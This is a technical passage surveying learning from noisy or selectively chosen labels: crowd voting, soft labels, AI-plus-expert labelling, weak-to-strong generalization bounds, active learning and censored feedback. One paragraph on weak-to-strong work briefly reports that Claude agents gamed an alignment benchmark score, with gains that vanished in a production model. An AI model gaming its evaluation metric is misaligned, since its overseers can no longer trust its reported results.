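2. Show each message in a larger set to one random worker at a time, and drop the message as soon as the majority so far agrees with the rough filter. If the filter is right about a message, this takes at most 2.5 labels on average. If the filter is wrong, the message survives with probability at least 4/7.
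3. Hold full votes on the survivors and on another small random sample. Train a second filter on an equal mix of messages that the rough filter got right and wrong.
4. Train a third filter on messages where the other two disagree, again using full votes, and let the three filters vote on new mail.

The last step relies on a 1990 theorem by Robert Schapire. If each filter has an error of at most p on the kind of mail it was trained for, the filters' majority vote has an error of at most 3p² − 2p³, which is 3.5% for p = 11.2%. The expensive worker votes are used only for small sets of messages, and no worker labels more than one message.

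The average cost is constant only when the target error ε is small enough that 1/√ε exceeds ln(m/δ), where m is the number of correct labels needed to reach an error of √ε. If we ignore the constants the theorem omits, the word filters meet this condition at a target error of 1% but not at 5%.

If fewer than half of the workers are perfect, a majority vote can return the wrong label and step 2 can drop the wrong messages. Suppose 40% are perfect and the other 60% mark every invoice as spam. Collecting more votes makes it more likely that the majority will label a legitimate invoice as spam. To fix this, Awasthi and colleagues ask an expert about a message on which the crowd is split, then stop using every worker who got it wrong. In this example, one expert answer about a legitimate invoice removes the whole 60%. In general, if a share α of workers is perfect, 2/α expert answers are enough,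 however large the dataset.

If no worker is perfect, learning an accurate filter becomes as hard as learning when no filter on the list fits the data, and no fast method is known for that problem in general. The company can still find its good workers if they are in the majority. Suppose good workers err on at most 2% of messages and bad ones on at least 8%. Two good workers then disagree on at most 4% of messages, while a good and a bad worker disagree on at least 6%. Comparing workers in pairs therefore separates the groups without an expert.

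Heinecke and Reyzin assume that each worker makes random errors at their own rate, but they don't require perfect workers or an expert. Their method uses votes to find the right labels for a small set of messages, tests the workers on that set, and gives the remaining messages to the best workers, with each message labelled once. This helps when skill varies widely. Using a worker who errs 5% of the time multiplies the data requirement by 1.23, compared with 25 for a crowd that errs 40% of the time.

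### Fifty people and ten thousand labels

Two hundred labels from one person are not independent if that person is unusually strict or careless. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering. If n labels come from people who supply m each, and any two labels from the same person have correlation r, an average over them is only as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent labels. For 10,000 labels from 50 people and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 913. Such a correlation does not take extreme differences between people. It would arise in the labelling errors if staff mislabelled 20% of the mail on average and their personal error rates had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

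Another 10,000 labels from the same 50 people would raise the figure only to 955, and no number of labels from them could raise it above 1,000. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 500 people would raise it to 5,128. The formula describes the precision of an average, such as the measured error of one fixed filter, and does not cover a filter that a program has chosen by looking at the data.

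How much the clustering matters depends on whose data the model will be used on. If the same 50 people supply that data, the model should learn their habits too. If other people supply it, a test on data from the original 50 can be misleading.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether BERT, a strong language model at the time, could tell who had written a piece of text. They used three datasets for which crowd workers wrote sentences or questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of 11,096 multiple-choice questions by 132 people, BERT could tell which of the five most productive writers had written a question, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, a set of over 400,000 sentence pairs, the scores were below 0.5.

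They then trained BERT without the examples written by certain authors, tested it on those examples, and compared its accuracy with that on an ordinary random split. On OpenBookQA, which has 5,457 questions by 84 people, accuracy fell for all five groups of held-out authors, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets it fell for about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI. To check that the held-out authors had not just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a productive author's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets but hardly changed on MNLI. They recommend that training and test data come from different people.

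In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on labels instead of texts. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people to predict how a particular person would rate a text for qualities such as politeness or offensiveness. Adding an ID number for each person considerably improved predictions on new texts when that person's other ratings were in the training data. For people with no ratings in the training data, neither the ID nor their age, gender, race and education helped noticeably. A new ID could not have helped, but the demographic details might have. They had helped with people in the training data, but mostly those with an unusual combination of attributes, which worked like an ID. The result may not carry over to the much stronger models that exist in 2026.

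### When there is no single right answer

Suppose 60% of a company's staff think a newsletter is spam and 40% don't, and none of them is making a mistake. If a random employee labels each message, the bound limits how often the filter will disagree with a random employee, and no filter can get below 40% error on this newsletter. If the company trains on majority votes, the bound limits how often the filter will disagree with the majority. A filter can then reach zero error on the newsletter while contradicting 40% of the staff. Both bounds are valid, and the company has to decide whether it wants the filter to agree with a random employee or with the majority.

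A third choice is to train the model to predict how people's votes split. The training target is then a *soft label*, which records each answer's share of the vote, here 60% and 40%. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of research on disagreement, reports that models trained on a single "gold" label do poorly on contested items, and that models trained on soft labels consistently outperform those trained on aggregated labels.

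But a handful of annotators gives only a rough estimate of the share of people who would choose each label. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (September 2026), Wang and Chau replace each soft label with a set of possible ones. If 80% of an item's annotators chose "cat", the set contains every distribution that gives "cat" at least 80%, however the rest is divided. They train one output of a network against the least favourable distribution in each set and another against the most favourable, then average the two predictions.

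They bound the excess risk of this average over the best single-output predictor that the same network could represent. Risk here is the expected log loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. The bound has the usual terms for capacity and sample size, a term for imperfect training, and a penalty for imprecision:

L × (average width of the sets).

The width of a set is the largest distance between any two distributions in it (20% in the cat example), and L limits how much the loss can vary between classes. More data shrinks this penalty only if it also makes the sets narrower. If the network's raw scores lie between −5 and 5, then L is 10, and an average width of 0.2 adds 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 to the bound. A bound with this penalty guarantees very little, because with ten classes, giving every class equal probability has a log loss of only 2.3.

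The theorem also requires that practically every set contain the true distribution of labels, which is hard to arrange with few annotators. If five randomly chosen staff members vote on the newsletter, the set contains the true 60–40 split only when exactly three of them choose spam, which happens 35% of the time. Any other result overstates the majority or puts it on the wrong side. Wang and Chau acknowledge that the condition may fail for sets built from finite annotations. The company could make failure rarer by lowering the minimum shares, but that would widen the sets and increase the penalty.

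The method can still work well where the guarantee provides little assurance. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each, it matched the 87.0% accuracy of an ensemble of five networks trained on soft labels. Its predicted probabilities also matched its actual accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the ensemble.

### Experts and AI sharing the work

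Many companies now let an AI model label most of the data and pay experts to label the rest. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a rule for dividing the work that lets a company choose the maximum share of wrong labels in the finished dataset and the probability of staying within it. For example, a company can ensure with 95% probability that at most 5% of the labels are wrong.

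The AI model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong at different levels of uncertainty. For each possible uncertainty threshold, the procedure computes an upper confidence limit on the share of the whole dataset that would be wrong if the company kept every AI label at or below that threshold. It picks the lowest threshold at which this limit exceeds 5%, and experts label everything at or above it.

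The proof needs no union bound, even though the procedure checks many thresholds. As the threshold rises, the company keeps more AI labels, so the share of errors never falls. The procedure can therefore go wrong only if the confidence limit fails at the threshold where that share first exceeds 5%. The proof assumes nothing about the accuracy of the AI model or the distribution of the data, because the only randomness is in the choice of items for the experts. It does assume that the experts' labels are correct.

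Candès and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o for three text datasets and ResNet-152, an image classifier, for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Task | Errors if AI labels everything | Share that experts did not need to label |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% |
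| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% |

The amount of expert work saved depends on a model's accuracy and on how well its uncertainty scores pick out its mistakes. ResNet-152 made more errors on ImageNet than GPT-4o made on misinformation, yet it saved over three times as much expert work because its uncertainty scores were better. Sending each article to either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whichever looked more reliable for it, raised the saving on political bias to 41.6%. Both language models are old now, so current ones may save more.

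If the AI labels 14% of the articles, a 5% limit on errors across the whole dataset allows more than a third of the AI's labels to be wrong. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the expected share of errors among the AI labels that the company accepts. The guarantee holds on average over repeated runs, so a single run can exceed the limit. It also requires the test items and a small expert-labelled set to be independent draws from the same distribution. With a 10% limit on ImageNet, the method accepted 73% of the labels from a classifier that was wrong 23% of the time, and 9.98% of the accepted labels were wrong.

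PAC labels guarantee the quality of one fixed dataset, and a model trained on it needs a separate bound for its error on new data. Suppose the dataset has 3,511 messages and at most 5% of the labels are wrong. If one of the roughly one million word filters disagrees with 3% of the labels, it misclassifies at most 8% of these messages. Uniform convergence adds at most 5 percentage points, so the filter's risk on new mail is at most 13%. This holds with probability at least 90%, allowing for the chance that either the labelling guarantee or the uniform convergence bound fails. The bound applies even though experts labelled the uncertain messages and the AI labelled the rest, but the messages must be a random sample of the mail that the filter will sort.

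## Can a model become more accurate than the people who labelled its data?

A model can fairly easily become more accurate than its labellers when their mistakes are scattered, as the linear classifier trained on CIFAR-N's noisy human labels did. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the dataset. Their proof relies on low-temperature sampling, in which the network nearly always plays the move it rates most probable. If different players blunder in different ways, that move can be a good one even in positions where each player often goes wrong, much as a majority vote can be right more often than any single voter.

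Systematic mistakes, such as marking every invoice as spam, are harder to overcome because they set a minimum on the worst-case error when any rule could be the true one. Each theorem that guarantees a model will overcome them adds an assumption about the true rule, the model or the data. A company relying on that guarantee has to know whether the assumption holds, preferably without collecting the true labels it lacks.

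### Small models in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available to test, they used a small model in place of the people. They trained a small language model on true labels, had it label fresh examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The labeller is usually called the teacher and the model trained on its labels the student. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

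PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model was the teacher. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, but students close in size to their teachers could recover more than 40%. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, as a reward model does. They also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confident predictions even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

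Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human teachers might do worse. First, future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say, so human mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Second, the large models had already been trained on a lot of human text, including competent answers to similar tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out.

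Later work has reported higher scores, but they may not carry over to other models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small Qwen models as teacher and student. Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in a production model, and Anthropic says the agents gamed the score in unexpected ways. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still describes partial recovery as typical.

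Nearly all the later work also uses models as teachers, so its evidence about people is indirect.

### Mistakes the student cannot express

Suppose the staff give each message a suspicion score instead of a yes-or-no label, and error means the average squared difference from the true score. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

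student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's. If the staff's error is 0.20 and the trained filter's misfit is 0.06, the filter's error is at most 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

The theorem requires two conditions besides the squared loss. The student's class of models must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two models in the class is also in the class. This holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. The target must also be realisable, meaning that some model in the class gives every message its true score.

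The proof is a piece of geometry. Let t be the teacher's scores, f the true scores, and s the student's, which are the closest to t that the class can produce. Since t − f = (t − s) + (s − f),

E(t − f)² = E(t − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E[(t − s)(s − f)].

The left side is the teacher's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. The last term cannot be negative. If it were, moving s slightly towards f would bring it closer to t. The class is convex and contains f, so it also contains every point on the line from s to f, and training would not have produced s when a closer point was available. Dropping the last term gives the bound.

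For example, suppose the staff score invoices too high, and also score long messages too high and short ones too low. The filter's features identify invoices but carry no information about length, so the filter reproduces the mistake about invoices but not the one about length. If the two mistakes are unrelated and contribute 0.14 and 0.06 to the staff's error, the filter's error is exactly 0.14. A filter that could reproduce both mistakes would have a misfit of zero and be no more accurate than the staff.

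The company can calculate the misfit from the staff's scores alone, but it can't check realisability that way. The scores of a student too crude to express the true rule will also differ from its teacher's. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model taught the worse one, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student lost. A misfit of 0.06 can therefore mean an improvement or a deterioration, depending on whether an assumption about the true scores holds.

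Their second theorem allows for a class that misses the target by a squared error of ε, and for a finite sample of n labels. It adds terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4) to the bound. Even an ε of 0.01 makes √ε equal to 0.1, which would cancel the gain of 0.06 unless the constant in front is small. The effect appears in one of their experiments, which used eight small teachers to train students to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight cases the student's error exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the simple bound failed. The teacher's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing between students, since the student with the lowest value also had the lowest true error. Calculating it requires true labels, though, because it includes the teacher's error.

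Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with the usual log loss. Their method reverses the standard training objective by measuring the KL divergence from the student's predictions to the teacher's, rather than from the teacher's to the student's. If the model class is not convex, the student must be a mixture of k models, which adds an error that shrinks as k grows. They still assume realisability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes an ideal case in which the gain exactly equals the misfit, but this case depends on an averaged teacher that nobody can generally compute.

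### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

Now suppose the staff mark an invoice as spam only if it contains the word "urgent". Each wrongly labelled invoice has many near-copies without that word, which the staff labelled correctly. A filter that treats near-copies alike can't reproduce the mistake without also marking all those copies as spam, against their labels. If the staff mark every invoice as spam, the near-copies have the same wrong label, so they can't correct the mistake.

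Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a bound. Take all the labelled examples of one true class, and let α be the share that the teacher got wrong. The bound depends on a number c, called the expansion. Whenever a sufficiently large set makes up a share p of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than a share c × p of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that gives neighbours the same label and fits the teacher's labels reasonably well,

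student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c).

With c = 0, this is the obvious limit, which is the student's disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's own error. A higher c lowers the limit. Lang and colleagues also prove versions that add a penalty for inputs where the student classifies neighbours differently.

The experiment tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a hand-written rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" occurred more often. It gave no label if the two words occurred equally often. The student was a linear classifier that used text features from SentenceBERT, a pre-trained language model. The bounds below come from a sharper version of the formula.

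| True class | Expansion c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, and the bounds had distinguished the two cases. Among reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones. The result depended heavily on the choice of features, because a student that counts words could have put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduced the rule exactly, without correcting any of its mistakes.

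Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion parameter c can be estimated from a finite sample, with an error that depends on a VC dimension. But the sample needs true labels, because the calculation has to separate the teacher's right answers from its wrong ones. The calculation also requires finding the set with the smallest expansion. They know no fast way to do that, so they searched only among sets produced by trained classifiers and may have overestimated c.

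### Stopping before the student copies the teacher

These theorems describe a student that has finished training, but in practice the best student may be one stopped early. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved this in *From Linear to Nonlinear* for a simple convolutional network taught by a linear one. In spam filtering, for example, some spam has an obvious sign such as a lottery prize, some has a subtle sign such as a slightly altered sender address, and some has both. The teacher can use only obvious signs, so it guesses on messages that have only subtle ones. It labels messages with both correctly, and the student learns to recognise the subtle signs from those.

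In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 30% of the examples had only hard signs, and the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%, about what guessing on 30% of the data would give. A student with 75 labels memorised them and did about as well as the teacher. With 2,000 labels, the student beat the teacher even after fitting every label. With 20,000, it became nearly perfect early in training, then got worse as it fitted the teacher's mistakes. Oh and colleagues prove the early success, but observed the later decline without proving it.

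Other proofs use simpler models. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can make up for a teacher that fitted its training data too closely, if the student's training penalises complicated solutions more heavily. As Oh and colleagues report, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved that a wide network of random features can outperform the narrower one that taught it. Their student has to stop training early because it has unlimited teacher-labelled data. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives an exact condition for some networks of this kind: the target's components above a certain degree of complexity must be negligible compared with the teacher's error, which can't be checked without knowing the target.

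Early stopping needs true labels too, if only a few. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, large students began to copy their teachers' errors within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than using the teacher's labels to choose when to stop. The company can't detect this problem from an ordinary generalisation bound, because a bound on disagreement with the recorded labels is lowest when the student copies the teacher perfectly.

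### Choosing labels and teachers

If some of the teacher's labels are better than others, the student can train on only the good ones. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the teacher's activations to train a small network that predicts whether a label is right, then keep the labels with the highest scores. In one test, a small Qwen model that solved 6.9% of chess puzzles taught a model more than twenty times its size. The student solved 38.1% after training on randomly chosen labels, 44.1% after training on trusted ones, and 39.9% after training on the same number of true labels. Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the network selected, because replacing the selected labels with the true ones still gave 43.6%.

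The small network must be trained on true labels. These can come from a different dataset, but the network became less reliable when the task format changed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to choose a cut-off that limits the share of wrong labels. In their main test they compare many cut-offs without correcting for the number tried, so the stated probability holds only for a cut-off fixed beforehand. The method relies on activations, which human labellers don't provide, and the paper leaves noisy human labels to future work.

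Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the most accurate teacher does not always produce the most accurate student, because the student's error depends on how much of the teacher's error it reproduces. Suppose two groups of staff both have an error of 0.20, and the filter can express 0.14 of the first group's error but only 0.02 of the second's. If the true rule is in the filter's class, the filter's error will be 0.14 with the first group and 0.02 with the second. In Li and Cai's own example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

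Li and Cai's results cover squared loss and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. The results don't assume anything about where the labels come from, so the teachers could be people, as long as each would always score the same message the same way. Li and Cai prove that, in this setting, it is impossible to tell from unlabelled messages and the teachers' scores alone whether training helps. They construct two situations with identical messages, teachers and students. In one, a student's error is 3 lower than its teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Without true labels, any method for telling the two situations apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

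A modest number of true labels can show whether a model is more accurate than the people who labelled its data. In Li and Cai's simulations, it took 175 true labels to have a 90% chance of deciding correctly for every teacher at once when there were two unrelated comparisons, and 749 when there were 256. The simulations used artificial data, and the number needed depends on the size of the gains or losses and on how noisy the true labels are. The company could use its expert audit to score a random sample of messages not used in training, then compare the filter's error on them with the staff's.

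## Do the bounds hold when examples are chosen instead of drawn at random?

An expert audit gives a fair estimate of a filter's error because the audited messages are a random sample of the mail. Training examples often aren't chosen at random. A program may select only the hardest messages for staff to label, a bank can see repayment records only for people it lent to, and an outsider may send in messages picked to mislead the filter. Even with perfect labels, such examples are not independent draws from the cases the model will be used on. Some guarantees still hold under these conditions, but others fail badly.

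In active learning, a program chooses which messages people should label from a large unlabelled stock. This greatly reduces the labelling needed for filters that flag every message above some suspicion score. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, calculates that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random labels but only about log₂(1/ε) well-chosen ones. For an error of 0.1%, that is about 10 labels instead of 1,000. The program sorts the messages by score and asks for the label of the middle one. If it is spam, the right cut-off can't be higher, so the program next asks about the message a quarter of the way up; if it is legitimate, the program asks about the one three quarters of the way up. Each answer halves the number of places where the cut-off could be.

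A cut-off that fits the sample can have an error above 0.1% only if the sample has no message from the 0.1% of mail just below the right cut-off, or none from the 0.1% just above it. With 3,688 random messages, the chance of that is at most 2 × 0.999^3688, or about 5%. A binary search for the cut-off among those messages then takes 12 labels.

The classical bound applies to this result unchanged, because the program chose only which labels to ask for. All 3,688 messages are in the sample, and the 12 answers determine the other labels. Dasgupta describes a method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, known as CAL, that does the same for any class of filters. It keeps every filter that fits the labels so far and asks for a message's label only if those filters disagree on it. If they agree, it records their answer as the label. This works only if the class contains a perfect filter. Otherwise the remaining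 filters can all be wrong about a message, and the method may already have discarded the best filter for getting one label wrong.

### A filter that never finds its mistake

Many practical methods keep only the filter that best fits the labels so far, and request a label for the message closest to its boundary. Dasgupta gives a small example, with data in four groups along a line, in which this approach settles permanently on the wrong filter. The labels below reproduce the example's error rates.

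| Group, from lowest to highest score | Share of mail | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Legitimate |
| 2 | 5% | Spam |
| 3 | 5% | Lower half legitimate, upper half spam |
| 4 | 45% | Spam |

The best cut-off lies just below group 2. It wrongly flags only the legitimate half of group 3, so its error is 2.5%. But if the program starts with ten random labels, there is a 60% chance that none of them comes from group 2. If the first boundary then falls in group 3, all later questions will be about messages in that group. The program ends up with a cut-off through the middle of group 3, which lets all the spam in group 2 through and has an error of 5%. More labels place that cut-off more precisely but don't move it to the best position.

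The company can't detect the problem from the training data, because the cut-off agrees with all 1,000 labels. If the company mistook the labelled examples for a random sample, the calculation for cut-offs would put the error below 0.37% with 95% confidence, but the real error is more than thirteen times that.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In experiments on text classification, *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) found no evidence that requesting labels for the texts the model was least sure about left the final sample with too many examples of some classes. That is mildly reassuring, but a sample with the right share of spam can still lack one kind of spam entirely.

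### Correcting the choice with weights

The program can avoid this trap by leaving part of the choice to chance. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, propose the following steps for each incoming message:

1. Look at the message and all earlier answers, and set a probability p of asking for the label.
2. Toss a coin that comes up heads with probability p, and ask only if it does.
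3. If the staff supply a label, give that example a weight of 1/p.
4. Pick the filter with the lowest weighted error, which is the total weight of its mistakes divided by the number of messages seen, labelled or not.

To see why the weighted error is unbiased, take any fixed filter and let its loss on a message be 1 if it gets the message wrong and 0 if it gets it right. With probability p, the message adds loss/p to the total, and with probability 1 − p it adds nothing. The expected contribution is

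p × (loss/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = loss,

which is what the message would have added if the staff had labelled everything. The expected weighted error of the filter is therefore its risk. The probability p may depend on the message and on every earlier answer, but not on the label that the program is about to ask for. As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains, the correction can be exact because the program sets the probabilities itself and so knows how biased its selection is.

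Suppose the program receives 10,000 messages from the four groups and requests labels for every message in group 3 and for each of the others with probability 0.1. It gets labels for about 50 of the 500 messages in group 2, and each of these has a weight of 10. The cut-off through group 3 now has a weighted error of about 5%, compared with 2.5% for the best cut-off, so the program can identify the better one. The staff have labelled about 1,450 messages instead of 10,000.

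A bound also has to allow for bad luck. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply, because earlier answers affect p and the contributions are therefore not independent. But whatever has happened so far, the next contribution has an expected value equal to the risk. The running total of the differences is what mathematicians call a martingale, and Azuma's inequality does for martingales with bounded steps roughly what Hoeffding's does for independent draws. If p never falls below some minimum p_min, then with probability 1 − δ the weighted errors of all M filters on the list are within

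(√2 / p_min) × √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of their risks after T messages. A minimum of 0.1 makes this ten times as wide as a minimum of 1, because a single message with a weight of 10 can move the average ten times as far. With a minimum of zero the formula gives no limit. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) still assumes a positive minimum in its own analysis of the method.

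Beygelzimer and colleagues also found a rule that lets p fall to zero safely. The program discards a filter only when its weighted error is clearly worse than the lowest one, and sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two remaining filters. For yes-or-no filters, p is 1 where the remaining filters disagree and 0 where they all agree. A message on which they agree would add the same loss to each, so skipping it doesn't change their ranking. The program in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) instead fills in the agreed label, and if that label is wrong, it counts equally against every remaining filter. In the four-group example, either program would keep requesting labels for group 2, because the remaining filters include cut-offs on both sides of it.

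Beygelzimer and colleagues tested a simpler version with a minimum probability of 0.1. On Spambase, a public set of emails, it had an error of 9.0% using 44.2% of the labels, compared with 8.9% for a filter trained on all the labels. Across five datasets, it used between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than when training on all of them.

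### How many labels the choice can save

The saving depends on how much of the mail is still in dispute once the program has ruled out the bad filters. Take all filters that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the mail, and find the share of mail on which at least two of them disagree. The disagreement coefficient, in the form given by *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026), is the largest value of

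θ = (share of mail in dispute) / r

over all r above the target error ε.

For cut-offs, θ is 2. Filters within r of the right one have cut-offs at most a share r of the mail above or below it, so they disagree only within a band holding 2r of the mail. For filters that flag an interval of scores, θ depends on how common spam is. If the right interval holds 1% of the mail, θ is 100. A filter that flags a tiny interval elsewhere differs from the right one on barely more than 1% of the mail, and tiny intervals can lie anywhere, so some of these filters disagree on every message. The program has to request labels for 100 messages on average before it finds its first spam, and until then it can't tell where the right interval lies.

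Dasgupta reports that when a perfect filter exists, CAL needs on the order of θ·d·ln(1/ε) labels for a class of VC dimension d, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Random sampling needs at least on the order of d/ε. The CAL figure isn't always the best possible, as a case in Price and Zhou's *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) shows. In a version with 1,024 filters, each of 1,024 messages is flagged by a different filter, and the labels of ten further messages give the right filter's number in binary. Asking for those ten labels is enough, but the filters disagree about every message, so a program that asks about any disputed message wastes most of its questions. Price and Zhou's algorithm needs at most about ln M times as many labels as the best possible method for the same mail, as long as the target error is at least a constant multiple of the best filter's error.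 They also proved that doing substantially better in general is NP-hard.

The savings are smaller when even the best filter on the list makes mistakes. Let η be its error rate, and let ε now be the excess risk over that filter. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that, for every class of VC dimension d, there is some source of data on which an active learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels. For random sampling, the figure is dη/ε². An active learner can skip the easy mail, but it has to ask repeatedly about kinds of message whose labels are nearly random. If the best filter has an error rate of 5%, choosing which messages to label can therefore cut the number of labels to about a twentieth, ignoring constants, but can't make it logarithmic in 1/ε.

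For about two decades, nobody knew whether this saving was possible for every class. Earlier bounds multiplied the active learner's label count by θ or a similar quantity, so they might not guarantee any saving for intervals and rare spam. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that factor. In the non-realisable case, where no filter on the list is perfect, the leading term in the number of labels is smaller than for random sampling by a factor proportional to η, whatever the class. The leading term dominates when ε is small compared with η. If a perfect filter exists, η is zero and the term vanishes, so the theorem doesn't remove the interval filter's need to search for the first spam message. The theorem also doesn't bound computing time.

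Experiments show a similar pattern. On 21 datasets, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found that requesting labels for the examples the classifier was least sure about reduced the number of labels needed by much more when the final classifier had a low error rate. They also proved that, for a variant of this method with logistic regression, the factor by which it reduces the labels needed is, in the long run, within a constant multiple of one divided by that error rate.

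Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, avoids the lower limit by letting the filter abstain on some messages, with a controlled penalty for doing so. The number of labels needed then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, with no assumption that noise is low. Most of the labels in the lower limit are needed to classify messages that are nearly as likely to be spam as not, and a filter that can pass those messages to a person doesn't have to learn to classify them.

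### When only some outcomes come to light

An active learner can request a label for any message, but a bank that lends only to people above a certain credit score never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This is known as censored feedback. A spam filter has the same problem if nobody looks in the junk folder, and so, to a lesser degree, does any model whose users correct only the outputs they see.

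Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*, start from two curves, one for good borrowers and one for borrowers who default. Each curve gives the share of its group who fall below any given credit score. A lending threshold leads to two kinds of mistake, rejecting good borrowers below it and accepting defaulters above it, so the two curves and the overall default rate determine its risk. If a curve is measured from n independent draws, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the whole curve is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one.

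Suppose a bank has 200 repaid loans from a time when it lent to everyone, and 50 of those borrowers had credit scores below 600. It then lends only to people who score above 600 and collects another 10,000 repaid loans. In the combined data, only 0.5% of good borrowers score below 600, while the estimate from the original 200 loans is about 25%. Yet the DKW inequality, applied as if the combined data were a random sample, would put the 0.5% figure within 1.3 percentage points of the true share.

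Yang and colleagues avoid this error by splitting the data at the threshold. The bank's good borrowers above 600 are a random sample of all good borrowers above 600, and the same is true below 600, so the DKW inequality holds for each part separately. To join the two parts into one curve, the bank needs to know what share of good borrowers belongs in each. It can estimate this only from the first 200 loans, which put the share below 600 at 25%, give or take 6 points. Further approvals above the threshold make the upper part of the curve more accurate, but they don't reduce that uncertainty or add to the 50 cases below 600.

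The bank can reduce both problems by exploring, which means approving some applicants below the threshold at random. This plays the same role as the minimum probability in importance weighting. Suppose another 10,000 good borrowers apply, 2,500 of them with scores below 600, and the bank approves 5% of low scorers at random. About 125 of the 2,500 get a loan. Counting each of them 20 times estimates the share of good borrowers with scores below 600 to within about 3.3 percentage points.

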